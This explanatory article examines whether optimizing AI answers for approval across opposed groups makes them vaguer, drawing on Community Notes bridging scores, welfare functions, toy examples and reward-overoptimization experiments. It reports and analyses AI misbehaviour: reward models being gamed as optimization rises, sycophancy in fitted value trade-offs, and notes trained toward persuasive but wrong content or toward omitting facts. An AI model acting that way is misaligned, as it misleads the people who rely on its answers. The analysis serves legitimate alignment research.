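# Does optimizing AI answers for approval across opposed groups make them vaguer?

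## What the question is and the terms it needs

Developers train AI language models partly on human approval. People rate samples of a model's output, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the samples they rated highly. On a divided subject, it matters who does the rating, since an answer that pleases one group may infuriate another. One response is an agreement-based reward, a score that is high only when people from groups that usually disagree all approve of a text. Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections and context to one another's posts, uses such a score to decide which notes the public sees, and AI systems now write some of those notes. Researchers have proposed similar scores for chatbots. The worry is that the easiest way to please everybody is to say very little. No published study appears to have measured whether this happens,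 so the available evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite.

Suppose a town lowered its speed limit from 30 to 20 mph in 2022. Police recorded 50 injuries on its roads in the year before and 37 in the year after. Drivers call the new limit pointless, residents strongly support it, and somebody asks an AI system whether injuries fell. It could answer "Yes, from 50 to 37, a fall of 26%," or "Road safety is a complex issue. Some people feel the new limit has helped, while others have concerns." The second answer isn't false and gives neither group much reason to be angry, but nobody learns anything from it. Which answer would score higher on an agreement-based reward depends on whether giving the number loses more approval among drivers than being vague loses among everyone.

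### How a reward shapes text

People can't rate every sentence a model writes during training, so developers collect a limited set of human ratings and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new text. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works when the raters disagree. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, had small groups of people in the UK write short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model then drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, and each participant rated six drafts for agreement on a seven-point scale. The researchers used those ratings to make pairs of drafts and trained the reward model to predict which draft in a pair a person would prefer, given the question and that person's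 written opinion. Because each prediction is about one person, the reward model can be used to estimate how several sides would react to the same text.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n candidate answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. This changes which answers people see but not the language model itself. Bakker and colleagues drew 16 candidates.

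Reinforcement learning changes the language model. The model writes, the reward model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring text more probable next time, over and over. Since the reward model is only an approximation, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL divergence measures, in nats, how much one probability distribution over outputs differs from another. Here, each text the new model writes has one probability under the new model and another under the original, and the divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

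KL divergence is also the usual measure of optimization pressure, meaning how far selection or training moves a model's outputs from where they started. Keeping the best of n drafts moves them by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For 16 drafts, that limit is about 1.8 nats. A shift of that size makes the selected texts, on a geometric average, about six times as likely as they were without selection. This is weak pressure, and the largest AI writer on Community Notes applies even less. It samples up to three drafts from each of its models and keeps the one with the best learned score, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning can move outputs much further. Optimizing any learned reward far enough may lead to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant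 to measure falls. In controlled experiments, researchers have measured how overoptimization grows with KL divergence.

### Two ways to score agreement

Suppose a reward model has predicted how much each of n people would approve of a text, and call those predictions u₁ to uₙ. Something has to turn them into a single number. Bakker and colleagues took their rule from welfare economics, where a social welfare function maps individual utilities to a collective score. They used the isoelastic family:

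W_α(u₁, …, uₙ) = [ (1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W₁(u₁, …, uₙ) = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain mean. At α = 1 it gives the nth root of the product, which ranks texts the same way as the product itself. As α goes to infinity the formula approaches the minimum, so the least satisfied person alone determines the result.

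Choosing the mean, product or minimum can change which answer wins in the speed-limit case. Say residents would approve of the specific answer at 0.9 and drivers at 0.4, while both would give the bland answer 0.6. The specific answer wins under the mean, 0.65 to 0.60. The two tie under the product, since 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6 both equal 0.36. The bland answer wins under the minimum, 0.6 to 0.4. The plain mean barely counts as an agreement-based reward, because one side's enthusiasm can offset the other's dislike. But if drivers respected a straight number enough to give the specific answer 0.65, it would win at every value of α. The formula has no built-in preference for bland answers, so any such preference has to come from the people or from the reward model's errors about them.

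The practical effect of α is less clear than the algebra suggests. When Bakker and colleagues compared welfare functions using human raters, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the minimum level of agreement. But the choice was among only 16 drafts, and stronger optimization might separate the functions more.

Community Notes reaches its score by another route. Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and nobody tells the system which contributors lean left or right. It infers their viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, set out the model. The predicted rating of note n by user u is

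rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this particular rater is. The factor f_u represents the rater's viewpoint and f_n the note's slant, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The note intercept, i_n, is the bridging score, which measures the approval that remains after accounting for raters' viewpoints.

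An example shows what the last two terms do. Suppose μ is 0.20 and every rater has average leniency. A slanted note gets an average rating of 0.60 from the side it favors and 0.10 from the other. The model represents the gap as a viewpoint term of plus or minus 0.25, which leaves i_n at 0.15. A second note gets 0.60 from both sides, so its viewpoint term is zero and its i_n is 0.40. If nine in ten of the slanted note's raters come from the side it favors, its raw average rises to 0.55, close to the second note's 0.60, but its i_n is still 0.15.

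The real algorithm favors viewpoint as the explanation for a rating even more strongly. It fits all the terms at once and penalizes the size of the intercepts five times as heavily as that of the viewpoint factors. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept i_n of at least 0.40 to be labeled "helpful". The intercept is still a standard measure. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the helpfulness score on data running to May 2026.

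Wojcik and colleagues' results are relevant to the speed-limit answers because they show that being inoffensive to both sides isn't enough to get a good bridging score. The notes with the highest intercepts tended to have a slant near zero, but so did the notes with the lowest, because a note can be neutral and still strike everyone as useless. Raters also judge whether a note adds helpful context to a specific post, and an empty note should do badly on that.

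### Ways of saying less

In everyday speech, "vague" can mean several different things, and a study that mixes them up will get muddled results. Hedging is wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "some argue". Vagueness is a lack of specifics, so that a statement could be true in many different situations. Omission is leaving out a relevant claim rather than weakening it. Claim density is the number of separate checkable claims per 100 words, and padding lowers it even if no claim is removed.

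The table shows each change applied to one sentence about the invented town. In the counts, the new limit is one claim and the change in injuries is another.

| Version | Sentence | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The town lowered its limit from 30 to 20 mph in 2022, and injuries fell from 50 to 37 in the year after. | 8.7 |
| Hedged | The town lowered its limit from 30 to 20 mph in 2022, and injuries may have fallen from 50 to 37 in the year after. | 8.0 |
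| Vague | The town lowered its limit some time ago, and injuries fell afterwards. | 16.7 |
| Omission | The town lowered its limit from 30 to 20 mph in 2022. | 8.3 |
| Padded | It is worth remembering in any discussion of this kind that the town lowered its limit from 30 to 20 mph in 2022, and that injuries fell from 50 to 37 in the year after. | 5.7 |
| More claims, fewer specifics | The town changed its speed limit, some drivers objected, the council held meetings, and injury figures moved. | 23.5 |

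Claim density hardly changes with the hedge or the omission, and it is much higher for the vague sentence in the last row than for the original. The vague sentence makes four checkable claims where the original made two, and in fewer words. Nobody in town could object to any of the four, because they leave out the figures and whether those figures rose or fell. A count of hedging words would not detect the vagueness either. Counting every date and figure as a separate claim would, so a researcher has to fix the counting rule in advance. Even then, a fair test needs separate measures of commitment, specificity and coverage, where coverage means checking an answer against a list of the facts it ought to contain.

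None of these changes is always a fault. Hedging is warranted only when the evidence is open. In the speed-limit case, the injury count is on record, so "injuries may have fallen" hedges a fact that anyone could look up. The cause is less certain. Chance alone would commonly produce a difference of about nine between two years with the same underlying risk and around 45 injuries each, and the town has only one year of data before the new limit, one year after it, and no comparison town. "The new limit may have made the roads safer" is about as much as those figures support. A model that replaced "the limit made the roads 26% safer" with that sentence would hedge more and give a better answer. Vagueness and omission can also be harmless. For example, most readers don't need to know the street where each accident happened.

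### The hypothesis and where it comes from

The concern in its current form comes from Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* argues that AI systems should write notes while humans keep the sole power to rate them. It also proposes training the AI writers on those ratings, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft, and the system would combine those predictions into an expected note intercept i_n, which would serve as the reward. The paper warns that maximizing only this predicted score would soon lead to a "safe, bland optimum", and elsewhere describes the danger as convergence on a single "optimally inoffensive" style. To counter this, it suggests extra reward for novelty, for instance for notes with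 an unusual framing or line of research.

Li and colleagues argue for this prediction, but their paper reports no experiment, and its wording is mostly about style and sameness. Notes could share one flat tone and still be full of dates and figures, so the idea that answers would also lose content goes beyond what they wrote. The paper also lists an opposite danger, that models trained to maximize helpfulness scores might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong but backed by what looks like solid evidence. Those notes would contain more claims, stated more confidently.

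In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley makes a parallel proposal for chatbots. He argues that an AI system should by default respond to a controversial question with the answer that has "maximum equal approval". To find it, people on each side would say in a survey whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. The answer chosen would be the one with the highest approval rate shared by all sides. Stray suggests that a model could learn to predict these judgments and guide the writing of answers, which would make his proposal an agreement-based reward in the full sense.

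Stray's own example shows why someone might worry. He asked a small language model whether the war in Gaza is a genocide and kept three of its answers. One concludes that it is not, and another that it may be. The third lists arguments on both sides and ends by calling for careful, nuanced analysis. Stray thinks the third is probably the right default. It sets out both cases in some detail, and only its conclusion is bland. Stray also objects to needless hedging. He writes that it would be tiresome to keep qualifying a fact as well supported as the roundness of the earth, though he would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them. He expects the criterion to favor rigor wherever people care about accuracy, because a side that noticed missing evidence would withhold its approval.

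Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since defined the idea formally in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. The Pareto frontier is the set of answers for which no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. Maximum equal approval is the point on this frontier where the gap between s₁ and s₂ is smallest. If the frontier is continuous and crosses the line s₁ = s₂, the answer at the crossing also has the highest minimum approval, so this definition is closely related to the welfare function with infinite α.

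The same team tested it with 7,434 people in the United States, who rated AI answers on 20 contested policy issues. A balanced answer, with one short paragraph for each side, came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. The next best type of answer came closest on 15%. Participants' comments give a rough idea of what balanced answers lack. Among people who liked the answer they saw, 10% of those shown a model's ordinary answer praised its evidence, compared with 3% of those shown a balanced one. Among people who disliked the answer, 20% of those shown a balanced one found it confusing, vague or otherwise unclear, compared with 10% for ordinary answers. But only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were from people who disliked them, compared with 7% for ordinary answers.

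So thin answers can win broad approval, at least on questions of value. The study doesn't show that optimizing for approval produces such answers, because the thinness came from the researchers' prompt, which told the model to stay under 150 words and take no side. The study also deliberately left out purely factual disputes. Stray and colleagues expect people on each side to object to misleading arguments and so push answers toward accuracy, but they say this still needs testing.

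The hypothesis that agreement-based rewards make answers vaguer really contains three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

For optimization to make answers vaguer, answers with fewer or weaker claims must first score higher across groups than the other answers a model might plausibly give to the same question. If people on both sides mark down empty answers heavily enough, this condition fails and the others hardly matter.

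Optimization then has to exploit that preference. Training a model to please both sides can also change other features of its answers, such as a sneering tone or a source that one side distrusts, and those changes may raise approval more than dropping facts would. A small amount of selection may also have no visible effect where long training would. A test should measure how commitment, specificity and coverage change as KL divergence rises, compared with a model trained equally hard on an ordinary reward.

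Finally, the loss has to go beyond removing claims that the evidence doesn't support. An answer should leave out the claim that the speed limit made the roads 26% safer, which the evidence doesn't support, but if it also leaves out the fall from 50 to 37, it omits a fact. Both omissions would lower a word count, so telling them apart requires a standard of evidence that doesn't depend on either group's approval.

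## Theory: when cross-group approval favors saying less

Some simple arithmetic shows how an agreement-based reward could strip facts out of an answer, and how it could put them back. Take an invented city that raised its minimum wage, and two groups of raters, L and R, who disagree about whether that was wise. All the numbers here are made up for illustration. A bland text, which reports only that the wage went up and that opinions differ, gets 60% approval in both groups. An AI system can add up to three claims, all of them true and well supported:

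- Claim 1 is the number of workers the raise covered. It adds 8 points of approval in L and 6 in R.
- Claim 2 is that low-paid workers' earnings rose by 9%. It adds 10 points in L and costs 15 in R.
- Claim 3 is that restaurants cut staff hours by 4%. It costs 12 points in L and adds 9 in R.

If these effects simply add up, the eight possible texts score as follows.

| Claims included | Group L | Group R | Mean | Minimum |
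|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 68 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| 2 | 70 | 45 | 57.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 48 | 69 | 58.5 | 48 |
| 1 and 2 | 78 | 51 | 64.5 | 51 |
| 1 and 3 | 56 | 75 | 65.5 | 56 |
| 2 and 3 | 58 | 54 | 56 | 54 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 66 | 60 | 63 | 60 |

A reward based on group L alone would select an answer with claims 1 and 2, which scores 78. A reward based on group R alone would select an answer with claims 1 and 3, which scores 75. Claim 1 alone scores highest under both the mean and the minimum, so the answer selected for both groups has one claim instead of two. It states how many workers the raise covered but not what happened to them.

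This happens because the two groups count equally. Taking the mean instead of the minimum gives the same result. If a share w of the raters belongs to L, claim 2 changes average approval by 10w − 15(1 − w), which is positive once w exceeds 0.60. Claim 3 raises the average only when w is below about 0.43. Under an ordinary reward, a lopsided pool of raters would therefore produce a partisan answer with two claims, while a balanced pool would produce the same thin answer as an agreement-based reward. An experiment that compared the two rewards using different raters could easily mistake the effect of the pool for the effect of the reward.

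Hedging claims 2 and 3 raises the minimum approval, but less than omitting them does. Suppose that writing "may have risen" and "may have cut" halves the effects of these claims, good and bad alike. With claim 1 still stated plainly, approval is 67 in L and 63 in R. The minimum is therefore 63, compared with 60 when the text asserts all three claims and 66 when it omits claims 2 and 3. More generally, if a hedge leaves a fraction k of each effect, the minimum is 66 − 6k, so optimizing for the minimum favors weakening the two claims until they almost disappear.

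### When raters mind what is missing

The example so far assumes that raters don't penalize omissions. Suppose instead that each missing claim lowers approval by p points in both groups. Claim 1 alone now scores 66 − 2p under the minimum, while the full answer still scores 60, so the full answer scores higher once p exceeds 3. The direction of drift therefore depends on whether raters penalize omissions. A fairly mild penalty could reverse it, since 3 points is small compared with the 12 and 15 points by which individual claims lower approval in this example.

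Under the minimum, the best answer goes directly from one claim to three, because R's gain from claim 3 offsets more than half of its loss from claim 2. Under the mean, there is an intermediate stage when p is between 1.5 and 2.5, where the best answer contains only claims 1 and 3 and is slanted toward R.

The 3-point threshold assumes that both groups mind every omission equally. People are probably quicker to notice when an answer leaves out a fact that helps their own side. If only L minds losing claim 2 and only R minds losing claim 3, the threshold doubles to 6 points. A rater who has never heard of the research on restaurant hours also can't mark an answer down for leaving it out.

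If a hedged mention of a claim is enough to avoid the penalty for omitting it, the hedged answer scores 63 whatever p is. That is higher than the score for claim 1 alone once p exceeds 1.5, and always higher than the full answer's 60. Plain assertion would win only if raters also penalized hedging by more than 1.5 points per hedged claim. Community Notes raters can tag a note as missing key points, but that tag is a complaint about omission. Raters who objected to missing facts but tolerated vague wording would teach a model to mention every claim without committing to any of them.

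How much raters mind an omission depends on what they imagine the answer would have said. Walter Dean and Rohit Parikh studied this in election campaigns, and Parikh presented the results in *The Logic of Campaigning* (2009). A candidate makes statements about a list of yes-or-no issues, and voters fill in whatever she hasn't addressed. Optimistic voters assume the best position that her statements leave open, pessimistic voters assume the worst, and expected-value voters average over all the possibilities. Silence can never hurt her with optimistic voters, because a statement can only rule out something they were hoping for, while a statement can never hurt her with pessimistic voters. Dean and Parikh prove that with expected-value voters, at least one of her best strategies always takes a stance on every issue. Parikh conjectures that candidates who stick to lines such as "God bless America"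 are counting on at least some optimists.

Dean and Parikh, however, add up utility across voters, while an agreement-based reward depends on each group's approval separately. In one of Parikh's examples, Hillary Clinton tells an audience in Indiana that she shot a duck as a child. Conservatives there like her more for it and liberals in Massachusetts like her less, but the gain is larger than the loss, so the remark helps her overall. If the reward were the lower of the two groups' approval, the remark would be a mistake unless her approval among liberals started far enough above her approval among conservatives to absorb the loss.

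The results for optimists and pessimists still hold when the minimum replaces the sum, because they hold for each voter separately. The result for expected-value voters doesn't. Suppose two voters want opposite stances on one issue, and each gains 1 from the stance they like and loses 1 from the other. Silence gives both of them 0, and either stance leaves one of them at −1. All three options tie under the sum, but silence wins under the minimum. So an agreement-based reward can favor silence even among people who read nothing good or bad into it, which is probably how many raters treat a gap they only half notice.

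Unlike a candidate choosing campaign positions, an AI cannot choose whether earnings rose. Real raters are also unlikely to reason as thoroughly as the voters in the model. Siler, Miles and Goldsmith (2017) prove in *The Complexity of Campaigning* that calculating a voter's utility from a set of statements is computationally hard for all three types of voter. The model is still useful because it raises the question of whether raters see silence on a sensitive subject as tact or concealment.

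### Claims in combination

In the example, each claim has a fixed effect on approval, regardless of the claims around it. In practice, members of R might accept the rise in earnings more readily if it were followed by the cut in hours, because the answer would seem fair. If presenting both findings together added a bonus of more than 6 points in each group, the full answer would win even without a penalty for omission. The balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested, which gave each side one paragraph, suggest that such a bonus is possible, though those answers dealt more with values than facts. Combining claims can also lower approval if one offensive sentence makes readers distrust the rest.

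The effect also depends heavily on how many facts resemble claim 1. Each additional fact that both groups welcome raises the minimum approval, so an agreement-based reward would encourage a model to add as many as it could find. The answer on the minimum wage might include the date of the vote, the number of workers covered and the wage in neighboring cities, but omit the two disputed findings, on earnings and hours.

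Selection also depends on the model writing a good answer in the first place. R might accept a report of the 9% rise if, for instance, it cited a source that R trusts. If the model writes such an answer only once in 100 drafts, best-of-16 will have one to choose from about 15% of the time. The rest of the time, a bland draft may win because the better answer is missing. Developers can prompt the model for less likely answers. One of the prompts in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tells a language model to write five bridging statements "from the tails of the distribution", each with a probability below 0.10. Reinforcement learning could go further and make a rare but successful answer common.

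### How far best-of-n would shift an answer

None of this gives the size of the effect, but a simple statistical model does. Suppose a model's drafts on some question vary both in their reward and in the number of claims they make, and that the two are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and the relation between them is linear. Call their correlation r, and let σ be the standard deviation of the number of claims. A draft that scores z standard deviations above average then differs from the average draft by r × σ × z claims. The draft that best-of-n selects scores on average M_n standard deviations above the mean, where M_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. Hence

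expected change in claims = r × σ × M_n

M_n is 1.03 for 4 drafts and 1.77 for 16. With r = −0.2 and σ = 3 claims, best-of-4 lowers the expected number of claims by about 0.6 and best-of-16 by about 1.1. The value of r is a guess, but it shows that a weak correlation is enough to produce this effect. At −0.2, the number of claims accounts for only 4% of the variance in reward, so a developer reading through drafts and scores might see no pattern. If r were +0.2, best-of-16 would instead raise the expected number by about 1.1.

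The loss grows slowly as drafts are added. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) relies on the classical result that M_n never exceeds √(2 ln n). Doubling the loss from best-of-16 would take roughly 3,000 drafts. With reinforcement learning, if the same normal model holds and training reaches the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, a KL divergence of D nats raises the reward by √(2D) standard deviations. At 10 nats, with the same r and σ, the answer would lose about 2.7 claims.

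The minimum-wage example shows how this formula can mislead. Suppose a model writes each of the eight texts equally often, so that its answers average 1.5 claims. The correlation between the number of claims and the minimum approval is just 0.02, so the formula predicts almost no change. But the average falls to 1.37 claims with best-of-4 and to 1.06 with best-of-16, because the highest-scoring text has only one claim. If texts are scored by mean approval instead, the correlation is +0.23, but the highest-scoring text still has only one claim. A near-zero or positive r on ordinary drafts therefore doesn't show that heavy selection will preserve the number of claims.

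Errors in the reward model can also affect which answers are selected. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers a true goal and a measurement error that are both normally distributed. Among the highest-scoring items, the correlation between the goal and the measured score falls toward zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. This result is reassuring only if the errors are about the same size everywhere. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if error sizes differ, then as the number of drafts grows without limit, the selected drafts end up at whatever level of true reward has the largest errors, even if picking at random would have been better. So the outcome of very strict selection could depend on which texts the reward model predicts worst. If it was trained on few ratings of detailed, contentious answers, its largest errors may be on those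 answers, and selection could then favor detail that neither group likes.

Taking the minimum over many groups makes such errors matter more. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, looked for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could share. They point out that if the minimum covers groups defined by age, gender, religiosity and so on, one low, possibly wrong prediction for one subgroup can exclude a statement that bridges the main divide. They therefore accepted statements that did well on either the minimum or a measure based on the Community Notes algorithm. Adding groups probably favors bland text, because a specific claim gives every subgroup something definite to object to.

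### Tact as a trade-off

Psychologists have modeled a similar conflict in ordinary conversation. In Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, the running example is a man called Bob who recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows about poetry, how good it was. Ann's opinion is a number of hearts from zero to three. The model gives each thing she might say, w, a total utility, and she is more likely to choose remarks with higher totals:

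U(w) = ω_inf × U_inf(w) + ω_soc × U_soc(w) + ω_pres × U_pres(w) − cost(w)

The informational utility U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that Bob assigns to Ann's true opinion after hearing her. The social utility U_soc is how good he would then expect his poem to be, since he wants it to be good. The presentational utility U_pres measures how well the remark makes Ann appear to have a certain mix of honesty and kindness. Longer remarks carry a larger penalty, and the weights ω reflect Ann's priorities.

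Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say in 12 scenarios, with eight options such as "It was terrible" and "It wasn't terrible". When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about bad work, participants strongly preferred phrases like "It wasn't terrible". A model with only information and kindness didn't reproduce that preference, but the full model did, and the data favored it over the next best version by a factor of at least 50,000. In that condition, the estimated weights were 0.54 for presentation, 0.36 for information and 0.11 for kindness. On this account, people are vague about bad news mostly to look both honest and kind, and only a little to make the listener feel good. "It wasn't terrible" is a confident statement rather than a hedge, but it leaves Bob unsure how good the poem was. It is arguably also false if Ann thought the poem deserved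 zero hearts.

An AI system that has to satisfy two hostile groups has a comparable reason to look fair to both. The model also gives the omission penalty p a more exact meaning. Because U_inf is a logarithm, leaving out a fact with k equally likely values lowers it by ln k. If raters value information at v points of approval per nat, p is v × ln k points. For a fact with four equally likely values, the penalty passes 3 points once v exceeds about 2.2. Leaving out something raters could have guessed barely lowers approval. But Ann wants to inform Bob whether or not he thanks her, while a language model trained only on approval has an incentive to inform people only to the extent that they reward it.

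In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the same equations to the remarks that AI systems chose in these scenarios. When a prompt told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make someone feel good rather than inform them, the fitted weight on information fell and the weight on presentation rose. The researchers consider this pattern a sign of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

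They also tracked two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, during training on human or synthetic preferences. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Both models ended up putting more weight on information when the training data emphasized truthfulness and following instructions than when it emphasized harmlessness, although the starting model mattered more than the data. But neither dataset required approval from opposed groups, and a choice among eight stock phrases about poems and cakes can't show whether a long answer loses facts.

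### Does vagueness win over opponents?

Politicians also face this incentive. *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences* (2026) cites 1970s models by Kenneth Shepsle and Benjamin Page in which imprecise positions attract voters who want different things. According to *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a 2023 experiment by Nasr with more than 22,000 people in 14 European countries found that vague messages let politicians broaden their appeal on divisive issues. Vagueness did better than an explicit position when avoiding objections was critical. An agreement-based reward creates a similar situation, because an objection from one group can be enough to give an answer a low score.

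But some explanations for political vagueness don't carry over to AI answers. Shepsle's depends on voters who like taking risks, whereas *Ideological Ambiguity and Political Spectrum* (2023) assumes that voters are risk-averse and cites evidence that they tend to dislike ambiguity from parties. It argues that centrist parties are vague anyway, because they often don't know where the median voter stands and vagueness harms them less than it harms extremists. A developer with a good reward model has less need to guess what people will approve of. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) proposes that politicians win over voters with opposite preferences by telling different voters about different ranges of possible policies, which a developer can't do with a single answer that both groups read.

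The most direct test comes from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They define a proposal as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would allow. Raters judge whether the proposal permits or prohibits each of a set of concrete cases. If x is the average verdict on a case, from 0 for "prohibits" to 1 for "permits", the case scores 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone gives the same clear verdict and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The proposal's ambiguity is its average score over the cases. The team used a language model to simulate the raters so that they could measure ambiguity at scale.

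Dong and colleagues applied the measure to statements from four public consultations on Pol.is, a website where participants post short statements and vote on one another's. One consultation was about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. Pol.is had sorted each consultation's participants into two opposed groups by their votes, and the team scored each statement by the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, as in the minimum-wage example. They expected ambiguous statements to score higher. In their main analysis, ambiguity had no significant link with the score in any consultation, and they found no stable positive link when they varied how much participation a statement needed to be included.

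They also looked at statements by the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts positions for small groups to endorse, using only groups that had started out divided. As ambiguity rose, fewer participants strongly agreed, more were neutral or agreed slightly, and the share who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness thus weakened support without winning over opponents. That lowers a statement's mean approval but may not lower the minimum, since supporters can approve less and still approve more than opponents do.

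This evidence counts against the hypothesis, but it has gaps. In a check on 20 university speech policies, the simulated raters' ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with those of human raters, and a noisy measure can hide a modest link. The analysis was observational and didn't account for statement length. People wrote the Pol.is statements without a reward model pushing them toward the extremes of what both groups would accept. A proposal that people interpret differently also has a different fault from a factual answer that leaves something out. For example, "The city raised its minimum wage, and the raise covered 40,000 workers" is unambiguous but leaves out whether earnings rose.

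## Controlled experiments: what happens when a reward model is optimized too hard

Those Pol.is statements couldn't show overoptimization because nobody optimized them against a reward model. Other experiments have measured it in some detail, though apparently never with an agreement-based reward. Their results still matter for answers on divided subjects, because a system that predicts two groups' approval can make the same mistakes as one that predicts a single average rating.

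### A model in place of the raters

Studying overoptimization requires measuring true quality at every stage, and collecting enough human ratings for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from earlier work at OpenAI and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to user requests. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

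They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The proxies' training labels always favored the answer with the higher gold score, so they had none of the inconsistency of human ratings. Any gap between the proxy and gold scores therefore arose because the proxy had learned imperfectly.

As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, leveled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

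Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the original model. The coefficient α mostly sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 drafts, correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

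With α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are round numbers chosen for illustration, the best-of-n curve has these values:

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), and its height is α²/(4β). Three drafts give more than half of the possible gain. The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so a developer who drew 1,000 drafts instead of the optimal 147 would lose only 5% of the gain. With 60,000 drafts, the loss would be a third. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would not notice this loss, because that score keeps rising.

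Results on individual questions are much less regular than the average. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 drafts, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and both its scores were high, at 0.95 and 0.55.

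Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores after optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. This could be a problem for an agreement-based reward that covers small groups, since the predicted approval of a group that has supplied only a few hundred ratings may be mostly noise.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty that developers usually add to reinforcement learning. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. It worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model only by limiting how far the language model moves from its starting point.

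### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. When selection raises the proxy score by one point, the gold score rises on average by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy score is real and the rest is luck. The gold score therefore rises less than the proxy score, but it never falls.

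Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, a proxy might learn to reward length itself, even in answers that are far too long. A reward model for two opposed groups could fail in a similar way. If both groups liked ordinary drafts that included a sentence admitting uncertainty, the model could give its highest scores to answers containing little else, although nobody had rated such an answer. It could equally learn that both groups like figures and citations, and reward answers stuffed with them.

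Fresh ratings should help, because they train the reward model on people's reactions to the new answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers retrain the reward model k times at equal steps during optimization, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by β × d × log k. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Community Notes is well placed to benefit, since people keep rating its AI-written notes.

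### How far best-of-n moves a model

The KL figures in the table come from the best-of-n formula given earlier, ln n − (n − 1)/n. It can be derived from u, the share of the model's output that has a lower reward than the chosen answer. For a single random draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n drafts, u has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, and the formula follows because the average of ln u is −1/n.

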